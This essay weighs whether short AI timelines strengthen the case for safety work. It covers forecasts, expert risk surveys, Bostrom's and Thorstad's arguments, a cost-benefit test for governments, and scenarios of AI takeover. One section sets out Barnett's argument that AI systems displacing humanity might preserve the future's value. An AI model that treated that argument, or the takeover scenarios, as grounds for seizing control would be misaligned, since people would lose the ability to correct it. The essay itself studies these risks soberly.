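# The Case for AI Safety Work When Timelines Are Short: People Alive Today and Future Generations

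## What is being argued, and how short timelines now are

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. One example is testing a new model before its release to see whether it will help a user make a dangerous virus. Supporters argue that such work deserves money and labour because it protects people alive now and because it protects the much larger number who may live later. Both arguments date from a time when expecting advanced AI "soon" meant expecting it in ten or twenty years. By late 2026 some forecasters expected the decisive developments in 2027. If they are right, the case for funding safety work might become stronger or weaker, or it might remain as strong but support different work.

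### Terms

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world. For example, someone might estimate a 50% chance that AI will be able to do any desk job by 2032. The choice of milestone matters as much as the year. Short timelines put this transformation within about five years. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks and would outdo even the best mathematicians, generals and salesmen.

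An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Examples include a plague that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, even if billions of people live under it. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. They might, for example, run the power grids, factories and armies, with no one able to switch them off, and leave people alive but without a say. Whether people survive a takeover matters a great deal in an argument based only on people alive today, and less in one based on the whole future.

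Longtermism is the view that the interests of people who will live centuries or millennia from now should weigh heavily in what we do today. A longtermist would pay extra to seal nuclear waste for ten thousand years instead of one hundred. The person-affecting view is that we should care about how life goes for people who exist anyway, not about whether more people come to exist. On this view, curing a sick child is good, but having an additional happy child is not good in itself. The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, saving a life a century from now counts about one nineteenth as much as saving one today.

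The future-generations case for safety work rests on the number and value of future lives, while the present-generation case rests only on the lives of people alive today.

### What a near date could change

For those who count only people alive today, it matters whether AI capable of killing everyone arrives in 2029 or 2110, because almost everyone now alive will have died of other causes by the later date. For someone who counts all future centuries, the difference is slight. Those who count only the living can measure the loss by remaining life expectancy, the average number of years people alive today have left. They can also put it in money, using the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price a small reduction in the risk of death. In the United States that value is about $10 million, so a rule that cuts the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people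 is worth about $10 million.

A short timeline can also change how much safety work achieves. This is usually measured in percentage points of risk, so lowering the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9% is a reduction of one point. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Three years may be too little time to reduce the risk at all. But if AI arrives while few people are working on safety, each of them may achieve more. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular date, leaving aside how likely that date is.

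A short timeline can also change what the work should be. A funder who expects AI in 2028 would gain little from funding a doctoral programme whose first students graduate in 2031, and more from funding tests on the models that companies are building now. An earlier date can put more people alive today at risk, but it may also leave less time to protect them.

### When forecasters expect powerful AI

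The earliest commonly cited dates come from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its spring forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gives somewhat later dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast alongside several others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the results of the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

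| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Spring 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, as given by Forethought | 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, list of questions on AGI | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
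| Ord, Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey, Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
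| AI Impacts survey, Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the milestones being forecast. Software engineering is a single trade in which AI companies can measure their progress, while "every occupation" includes those where AI has progressed least. In the bottom row, the same survey produced dates 56 years apart for "every task" and "every occupation". According to Portfolio, the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the differing definitions and framing explain part of it. Neither date is very reliable as a forecast of a specific year. The change over time in answers to the same question is better evidence. The date for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

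Different conditions explain more of the gap between forecasts. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Its median expert gives that an 80% chance, and 2050 is the middle date if it happens. Without that condition, the year by which the chance reaches 50% is somewhere in the later 2050s. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a middle date of 2047.

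The forecasts also differ in method. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute collect judgements from many people, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates trends. Its simplest model uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the coding milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone would be reached in the spring of 2028.

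The first of those inputs is shaky. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thinks these figures are too low. With a 10% gain, the same calculation puts the milestone in late 2029. A starting gain one-tenth the size delays the milestone by about a year and a half, so the result depends far more on the trend continuing than on where it starts. The project also extrapolated from company revenue and from the length of task that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. Its forecasters found this agreement somewhat reassuring, but they acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

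They also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the coding milestone would fall in mid-2027. In November 2026 the project published another update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI does the research that makes better AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the update as one of several reactions to a new METR report. He agrees with the direction but puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

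Some evidence suggests the slower forecasts are out of date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The AI Impacts answers are older, from December 2024. Late dates for demanding milestones could still be right, because a panel can underestimate progress in software and be correct that other occupations will take decades.

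A single year is a poor summary of what most of these people believe. Kokotajlo's most likely year for expert-level AI was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's range runs from 3 years to 100, and he argues for plans that cover all of it. His estimate gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo's gives expert-level AI a better than even chance of arriving by 2031. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a stricter milestone a roughly 20% chance of being reached by 2039, which implies a lower chance by 2031. Informed people therefore put the probability of short timelines anywhere from fairly small to better than even, and the case for acting on short timelines has to work at those odds.

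### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The most frequently quoted figures also come from AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another version of the question, which specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, had a median of 10%.

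In the more recent December 2024 round, the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean 18.3%, Portfolio reports. The median doubled, but opinion shifted less than that suggests. The mean rose by only two points, and since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the middle respondent from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers is more informative, with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The question covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but have no power, so the 10% is not for extinction alone.

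The sample also has limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got responses from about 10%, and the analysis included 1,580 people. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers were very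 different and suggest that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. But people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. A researcher who worries mainly about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5%, which would be a very large risk.

Risk estimates vary as much with the outcome being forecast as with the people surveyed. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 10% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also used a lower threshold, with more than a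 million deaths or a loss above $100 billion as examples. Those experts saw at least a 10% chance of such harm within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. A financial disaster could meet that threshold, so the result is weak evidence about the chance of extinction or takeover.

Some well-known researchers have named shorter periods. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke that month of a "meaningful risk" of losing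 control irreversibly in the very near term. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. Both men already thought the danger was serious, and their views are better evidence of how far alarm has spread among specialists than of how likely a catastrophe is.

The Forecasting Research Institute has the most direct evidence on whether advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. Its experts gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast for the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed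 that the risk is higher in the rapid scenario because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before the death toll grew that large.

The fivefold difference probably overstates the effect of the date alone. The slow world's average risk is lower partly because it includes futures in which such powerful AI never comes. Isolating the date would require comparing the same AI arriving in 2030 and in 2050. Still, the reason the experts gave concerns speed itself, which gives some support to the belief that an early arrival is riskier.

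People who take short timelines seriously draw three different conclusions. Some argue that a catastrophe would prevent every future life that might have followed, so reducing the risk is very valuable whenever the catastrophe might happen. Others argue that the danger to people already alive is enough to justify spending on safety work. A third group, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a 2026 paper, also starts from people alive today but considers how superintelligence could help them, for example by curing the diseases of old age. They conclude that launching it sooner, at some risk, may be better for those people than a long wait.

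## The case from future generations

Most versions of the future-generations case build on a calculation that long predates forecasts of superintelligence in 2027. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread to other stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, holds about 10 trillion stars, and that 10 billion people could live around an average one. That makes 10²³ people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every second's delay in settling the stars means more than 10 trillion fewer lives. A second estimate, which replaces biological people with simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, comes to about 10²⁹ fewer lives for each second of delay.

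Bostrom grants that these numbers look like an argument for hurrying, but he concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but later writers mostly use it for the loss from extinction, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

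Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. One percent of that is 10 million years, so a delay would have to last about that long to lose as much value as one added percentage point of risk. The number of people around each star affects both losses equally, so it cancels out. Someone who finds the supercluster far-fetched can therefore drop the 10²³ and keep the conclusion, provided the future is very long compared with the delay.

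Bostrom addressed the argument mainly to utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, and told them to "Minimize existential risk!" Some critics think this places too great a burden on the present generation. The argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but it does assume that future lives will be worth living, that each additional life adds roughly as much value as the last, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived.

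### A smaller future, and a discount rate

Suppose nobody ever leaves Earth, the population stays at 8 billion, and people live for 80 years, so 100 million are born each year. If humanity lasts another 100,000 years, about a third as long as it has already existed, 10 trillion people will be born. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then save 100 billion future lives in expectation, compared with 80 million among people alive today, and would justify a delay of 1,000 years.

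The date of the catastrophe hardly affects the size of the loss. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, a catastrophe in 3 years destroys 99,997 years of human life, and one in 30 years destroys 99,970. The earlier catastrophe is worse by about 0.03%. Someone who accepted this argument when AI seemed 30 years away has no reason to think the stakes have grown or shrunk now that it may be 3 years away.

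A discount rate on future lives changes both results. The table applies several rates to the same 100,000-year future.

| Yearly discount rate | Future lives, after discounting | Value of one percentage point | How much worse a catastrophe is in 3 years than in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 trillion | 100 billion lives | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 1 billion lives | 3% |
| 1% | 10 billion | 100 million lives | 31% |
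| 3% | 3.3 billion | 33 million lives | 122% |

Discounting future lives by even 0.1% a year removes 99% of their total weight. At 3%, within the range economists commonly use, all future generations together count for less than the 8 billion people alive today. The date of a catastrophe also starts to matter, because a later one destroys lives that count for less.

Bostrom held that his conclusion would survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. Much of the supercluster is tens of millions of light years away, so reaching it would take at least tens of millions of years. Over 10 million years, a discount rate of 0.001% a year shrinks a benefit by a factor of about 10⁴³. Anyone who discounts future lives at an ordinary rate in effect rejects the argument and has to judge safety work mostly by what it does for people alive today and their near descendants.

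People commonly discount future benefits for two reasons. One is a preference for benefits simply because they come sooner, which many philosophers find hard to defend because a child's pain in 2300 hurts as much as a child's pain today. The other is uncertainty, since a benefit planned for the year 5000 is worth less if there may be nobody around to enjoy it. People who believe existential risk is high have to take this second reason seriously, and it leads to the most developed objection to the whole argument.

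### Surviving one danger only to meet the next

The philosopher Thorstad (2023) raises the objection in *High risk, low reward*. He counts future lives in full but doubts that preventing a catastrophe this century has astronomical value. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

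Now suppose that safety work halves the risk in this century only, from 20% to 10%. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, so ten extra percentage points of survival are worth half a century. If the work had instead halved a 2% risk to 1%, humanity could expect 50 centuries, counted the same way, and the one extra point would again be worth half a century. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth exactly one century of human life, whatever the risk was.

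In the 100,000-year example, a century holds 10 billion lives. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, removing one percentage point of this century's risk saves an expected 500 million lives. That is still more than the 80 million living people it saves, but it is one two-hundredth of the 100 billion calculated above. The earlier figure was higher because an expected future of 100,000 years implies a risk of only about 0.1% per century. Many people who call for safety work believe the present danger is far greater than that. The higher they think the risk is in every century, the fewer future lives they should expect to save by removing one point from this century's risk.

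*High risk, low reward* then considers several assumptions that could restore the larger number. Future centuries might be worth more than this one because more people live in them or live better. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. Growth therefore raises the value of safety work most when risk is already low. Safety work might instead lower the risk in every century to come, but a permanent cut of a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

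The argument holds up under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level. The next table gives Thorstad's values for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, as multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
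| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

A person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life after it, should put a great deal of effort into surviving the weekend. If the odds were the same every day for a year, that person would almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time. Humanity's efforts to survive have astronomical value only if its situation resembles the first case.

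Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall as far as needed. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little explanation of how that would cut the risk by such a huge factor. Even a perfect union of all nations would raise the weight that a large country gives to existential risk by at most about twenty times, since several countries already hold 5% of the world's people. Others expect richer societies to buy more safety. The leading model of this kind assumes that the danger comes from consumption and that societies spend optimally on safety. But the dangers of AI and engineered diseases come from technology, and governments have so far spent too little on reducing them. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach them too.

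### Does AI end the time of perils?

Supporters of the hypothesis give several reasons why risk should fall. The EA Forum's reference entry *time of perils* quotes a list that the researcher Carl Shulman wrote in 2022. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would help against disease. AI that shares human aims would block threats from AI that does not. Advanced technology would also make policies permanent. For example, AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

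A second reply is that the hypothesis doesn't have to be proven or even probable. Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes large. The table shows the size of the effect. If we give a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance to a constant 20% per century, then cutting the present risk to 18% is worth about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times the 0.1 centuries that the constant-risk model alone gives, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case. The value would be astronomical only if later risk were lower still or value grew over time. Thorstad has answered that a strong claim needs evidence before anyone gives it even a 1% chance. Chappell's reasoning is sound, but it moves the dispute to what the right probability is.

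For the argument to work, the risk probably has to fall steeply. A commenter on Chappell's essay pointed out that, if time has no end, the expected future is infinite even if the risk declines only gradually, in proportion to the number of centuries survived. But if the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on for a billion years, the expected future is about 58 centuries. A slow decline in risk would therefore support the argument much less than a sudden one.

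AI is the best candidate for such a passage, though *High risk, low reward* sets the possibility aside in a footnote as too large a question to settle there. If superintelligence arrives within a few years and people keep control of it, the dangerous period might last decades instead of centuries. But by the formula behind the table, shortening that period from two centuries to one raises the value only from 16 centuries to 20, while lowering the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% multiplies the value by ten. An early arrival therefore strengthens the reply much less than good reasons to believe that AI would keep the world safe afterwards.

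The date when superintelligence arrives doesn't supply those reasons by itself. If several rival states had superintelligence, they could invent new weapons faster, and a hurried arrival would leave less time to agree on the treaties that AI is supposed to enforce. Lasting enforcement could also do harm, since AI police could protect a tyrant for as long as they could protect a treaty. According to Forethought's *better futures*, events are likely to soon set the world on a lasting course. This is why some longtermists also work on improving the future if takeover is avoided.

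Still, AI fits the hypothesis better than most dangers do. A nuclear war can happen in any year as long as the weapons exist, so its risk adds up over the centuries. Much of the risk from superintelligence comes from building it for the first time. If the first such systems do what people want and then help to control later ones, that part of the danger is over for good. Assuming a constant risk per century describes this badly, so it would be a mistake to infer from that assumption that AI safety work is worth at most one century. It would also be a mistake to assume that the later safety is guaranteed.

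### If AI systems inherit the future

Both sides of that dispute assume that a catastrophe would leave the future empty. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics and ethics of AI, rejects this assumption for AI takeover. An asteroid that killed everyone would also end civilisation, but AI systems that killed or displaced everyone might go on to build their own, spread through the galaxies and live in enormous numbers. If their lives had value, most of what Bostrom counts in his argument would still come about.

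Barnett agrees that the death of everyone now alive would be a terrible loss. But he points out that every generation dies and is replaced by another, and nobody regards that as the loss of the whole future. If AI systems replace us instead of children, the people who die are the main losers. Anyone who says that far more is at stake must either show that the AI systems' lives would be worth less or admit to valuing the human species for its own sake. An impartial utilitarian cannot value the species that way. Barnett adds that delaying AI would deprive living people of the medical advances it might bring, which makes it more important to supply the missing argument that AI lives would be worth less.

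The objection has some support in the original argument. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and this definition does not mention humans. His larger estimate includes only simulated minds.

Critics reply first that AI systems may have no experiences. On most views, a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing would be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI takeover also believe that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so they can't easily assume that AI lacks it. Nobody currently knows how to determine whether AI systems are conscious.

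The second reply is that AI systems, even conscious ones, might have aims that lead them to fill the universe with suffering or with things people would find worthless. Human children inherit much of their parents' nature and culture, so the next generation will probably care about friendship, fairness and pleasure. If an AI system has seized power against human wishes, its aims already differ from ours in at least one important way. Barnett points out that companies train AI on human writing, so its aims won't be arbitrary, and that its values could as easily turn out better than ours as worse. Some critics accept the charge of favouring humanity. They see no neutral standpoint from which to judge a future, and they prefer a future shaped by what people care about.

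The conclusion depends mainly on how much a world run by AI successors would be worth, averaged over all these uncertainties, compared with a world that people still control. If it would be worth 90% as much, then in the 100,000-year example with low later risk, one percentage point of takeover risk means an expected loss equivalent to a tenth of 100 billion lives, or 10 billion. That is 125 times the expected loss of living people if a takeover kills everyone. The loss to the future would be smaller than the loss to the living only if the successors' world were worth at least 99.9% as much, so Barnett's objection depends on the two worlds being worth nearly the same, or on the successors' world being worth more. If it were worth more, the same arithmetic would count a takeover as a gain for the future.

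Barnett thinks people should suspend judgement because they don't know whether the successors would be better or worse. But people who stay in control can study whether AI systems have experiences, and can later share the future with them or even hand it over. After a takeover, people can't reverse the decision if they were wrong. This is a reason to expect the world under human control to be worth more, provided that people would use the time well. It doesn't show how much more, and Barnett is right that advocates of delay have seldom argued for the premise openly. The objection also doesn't apply to some AI catastrophes. If terrorists used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, there might be no successors.

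### What a near date leaves of the argument

Preventing a catastrophe in 2029 matters as much as preventing one in 2056 to someone who gives future lives full weight, expects later risk to be low and thinks that AI successors would probably be a poor replacement for humans. But a near date can change how much risk anyone is able to remove. In the 100,000-year example, a programme that lowers the risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves 100,000 future lives in expectation, or 500 if every century carries a 20% risk. The same programme would save none if it started too late to affect the systems that matter.

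The argument also does not favour preparing for an early arrival over a late one. Removing a point of risk in 2045 is worth almost exactly as much as removing one in 2028, so a funder should put money where it removes the most risk. Urgency needs a separate justification, such as evidence that the chance to help will soon be gone.

The argument also needs a separate estimate of the danger, because a very large future can make a small probability of catastrophe worth acting on but cannot make the catastrophe more likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk weaken the wider case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive. Although Thorstad has doubts about astronomical value, he allows that some efforts to reduce existential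 risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

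## The case from people alive today

In 2022, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, often introduced the danger from AI by asking listeners to care about people in the distant future. Scott Alexander's blog post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) called this a roundabout way to warn people about something that might soon kill them. It cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that forecast was right, anyone under about 50 had a good chance of living to see transformative AI, which might kill "you and everyone you know" if its aims went wrong. Many forecasts now give earlier dates, so the warning also applies to many people in their seventies.

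Alexander granted that caring about the far future can change which option seems best. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today, but a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. However, nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and he thought the two views rarely lead to different choices in practice.

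Neel Nanda, a researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had made much the same case two months earlier. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, argued that two claims justify most of what effective altruists do about existential risk: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that disease, including engineered disease, has at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Nanda doubts that we should simply maximise total well-being, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and cares more about people alive today than about people in the distant future. He still works full time on AI safety and thinks these disagreements with longtermists make no important difference to what he does.

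Outside this circle, the Slow Boring newsletter article *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise argued that reducing existential risk seems important without any "big philosophy ideas". Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, went further, saying that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. He noticed that people who first say AI wouldn't kill anyone often turn out to believe that the AI in question won't exist in their lifetimes. He therefore advises discussing when such AI might arrive before discussing its dangers. His evidence is his own conversations and the short horizons of politics and business, which support this advice better than the sweeping claim in his title.

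Alexander, Nanda and Herd are all concerned with persuasion as well as truth. A frightening message can persuade people without showing that safety work is worth the resources it requires. Several readers of Alexander's essay also doubted that the two moral views would continue to support the same work.

### Where the two views might part

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, wrote the longest reply. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he thought campaigners should promote what they fundamentally care about, because people who have adopted only a means to that end may stop serving it when circumstances change. For example, someone who gives up beef for health reasons may eat more chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who cares about animals.

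MacAskill gave three ways this could happen with AI. People who care only about extinction may ignore the risk that AI does what it is told but locks in bad values. If progress slows, recruits who joined because they feared for their own lives may drift away. And people who learn how powerful AI could be may decide that its benefits to them outweigh a small risk, and try to speed up its development. The last possibility is a problem for the present-generation case, because such people would count the same lives as Alexander and reach the opposite conclusion.

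Another reader pointed out that longtermists need existential risk to fall to a low level and stay there, as Thorstad's argument also implies. Someone who cares only about people alive today wants risk to be as low as possible while those people are alive. Both would fund tests of next year's AI models, but only the longtermist has much reason to fund institutions that will still control AI in 2300.

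The present-generation case is also more sensitive to the size of the risk. One commenter on Alexander's essay argued that if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were 0.1%, a longtermist would still rank it among the world's most important problems, but someone who discounts the future at 5% a year might not. Another calculated that a 10% chance of extinction over the next century averages about 7 million deaths a year, a 1% chance about 700,000, and a 0.1% chance about 70,000. The last would still be a serious problem, but one of many. So people who rely on this case need a reasonably good estimate of the risk, while the future-generations case holds even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

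### What one percentage point is worth

The calculations in this part use round numbers for illustration. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and an imminent catastrophe will kill everyone unless something stops it. Lowering its probability by one percentage point adds 0.4 years, or about five months, to each person's expected life. Across 8.2 billion people, that is about 3.3 billion years of life. In this sense, AI safety work can extend life expectancy, just as vaccines and seat belts do.

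The five extra months are an average. The work has a 1 in 100 chance of giving everyone back 40 years, and otherwise makes no difference to whether people live.

The later the catastrophe, the more people alive today will have already died of something else. A simple way to include this is to assume that one person in 40 dies each year, whatever their age. Anyone alive when the catastrophe happens would then have expected to live another 40 years, so the expected loss per person alive today is 40 years multiplied by the chance of surviving until then. That chance is 93% for a catastrophe in 3 years and 47% for one in 30. The expected loss from a catastrophe *t* years away is therefore 40 × *e*^(−*t*/40) years. With a 3% discount rate on future years of life, it becomes *e*^(−0.055*t*)/0.055.

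| Catastrophe happens in | Expected years lost by someone alive today | The same, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37 | 15 |
| 10 years | 31 | 10 |
| 30 years | 19 | 3.5 |
| 60 years | 9 | 0.7 |
| 100 years | 3 | 0.1 |

Removing a percentage point of risk is therefore worth about twice as much to people alive today if the danger is 3 years away instead of 30, and more than four times as much with discounting. In the case from future generations, without discounting, the same change of date changed the value by 0.03%.

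A constant death rate is unrealistic, because old people die at higher rates than young ones. If remaining lifespans were instead spread evenly from 0 to 80 years, the average would still be 40. The average person would again lose 37 years to a catastrophe in 3 years, but would lose 16 to one in 30 years, 2.5 to one in 60 years, and none to one in a century. The table therefore overstates the loss from later catastrophes, and the gap between near and later ones is probably somewhat larger than it shows.

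How much the date of a catastrophe matters also depends on whether we count people born from now on. A catastrophe in 2056 would kill people in their twenties who haven't been born yet. If population and ages stay as they are now, it would destroy as many years of life, without discounting, as a catastrophe tomorrow. A person-affecting view can count many of these people, because they will be born whether or not the safety work goes ahead. A couple expecting a baby next spring would surely want the baby counted. The more of these people we count, the less it matters how soon the catastrophe comes.

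Even on the strict count, three years of research that lowers the risk by half a percentage point would help people alive today no more than thirty years of research that lowers it by a full point.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

The calculation so far gives the benefit in years of life, but a government also needs to know whether that benefit is worth the money. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, without appealing to longtermism. American agencies have long had to do these analyses for major regulations. They base the value of a statistical life mostly on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the Department of Transportation set this value at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

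Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years is about 1%, which they estimate is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

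They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network to detect new diseases in wastewater, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. The test then takes four steps:

1. A catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
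2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though every assumption in the last two steps is cautious. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. The next table compares several versions of the calculation.

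| Version | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious assumptions | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Cautious, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
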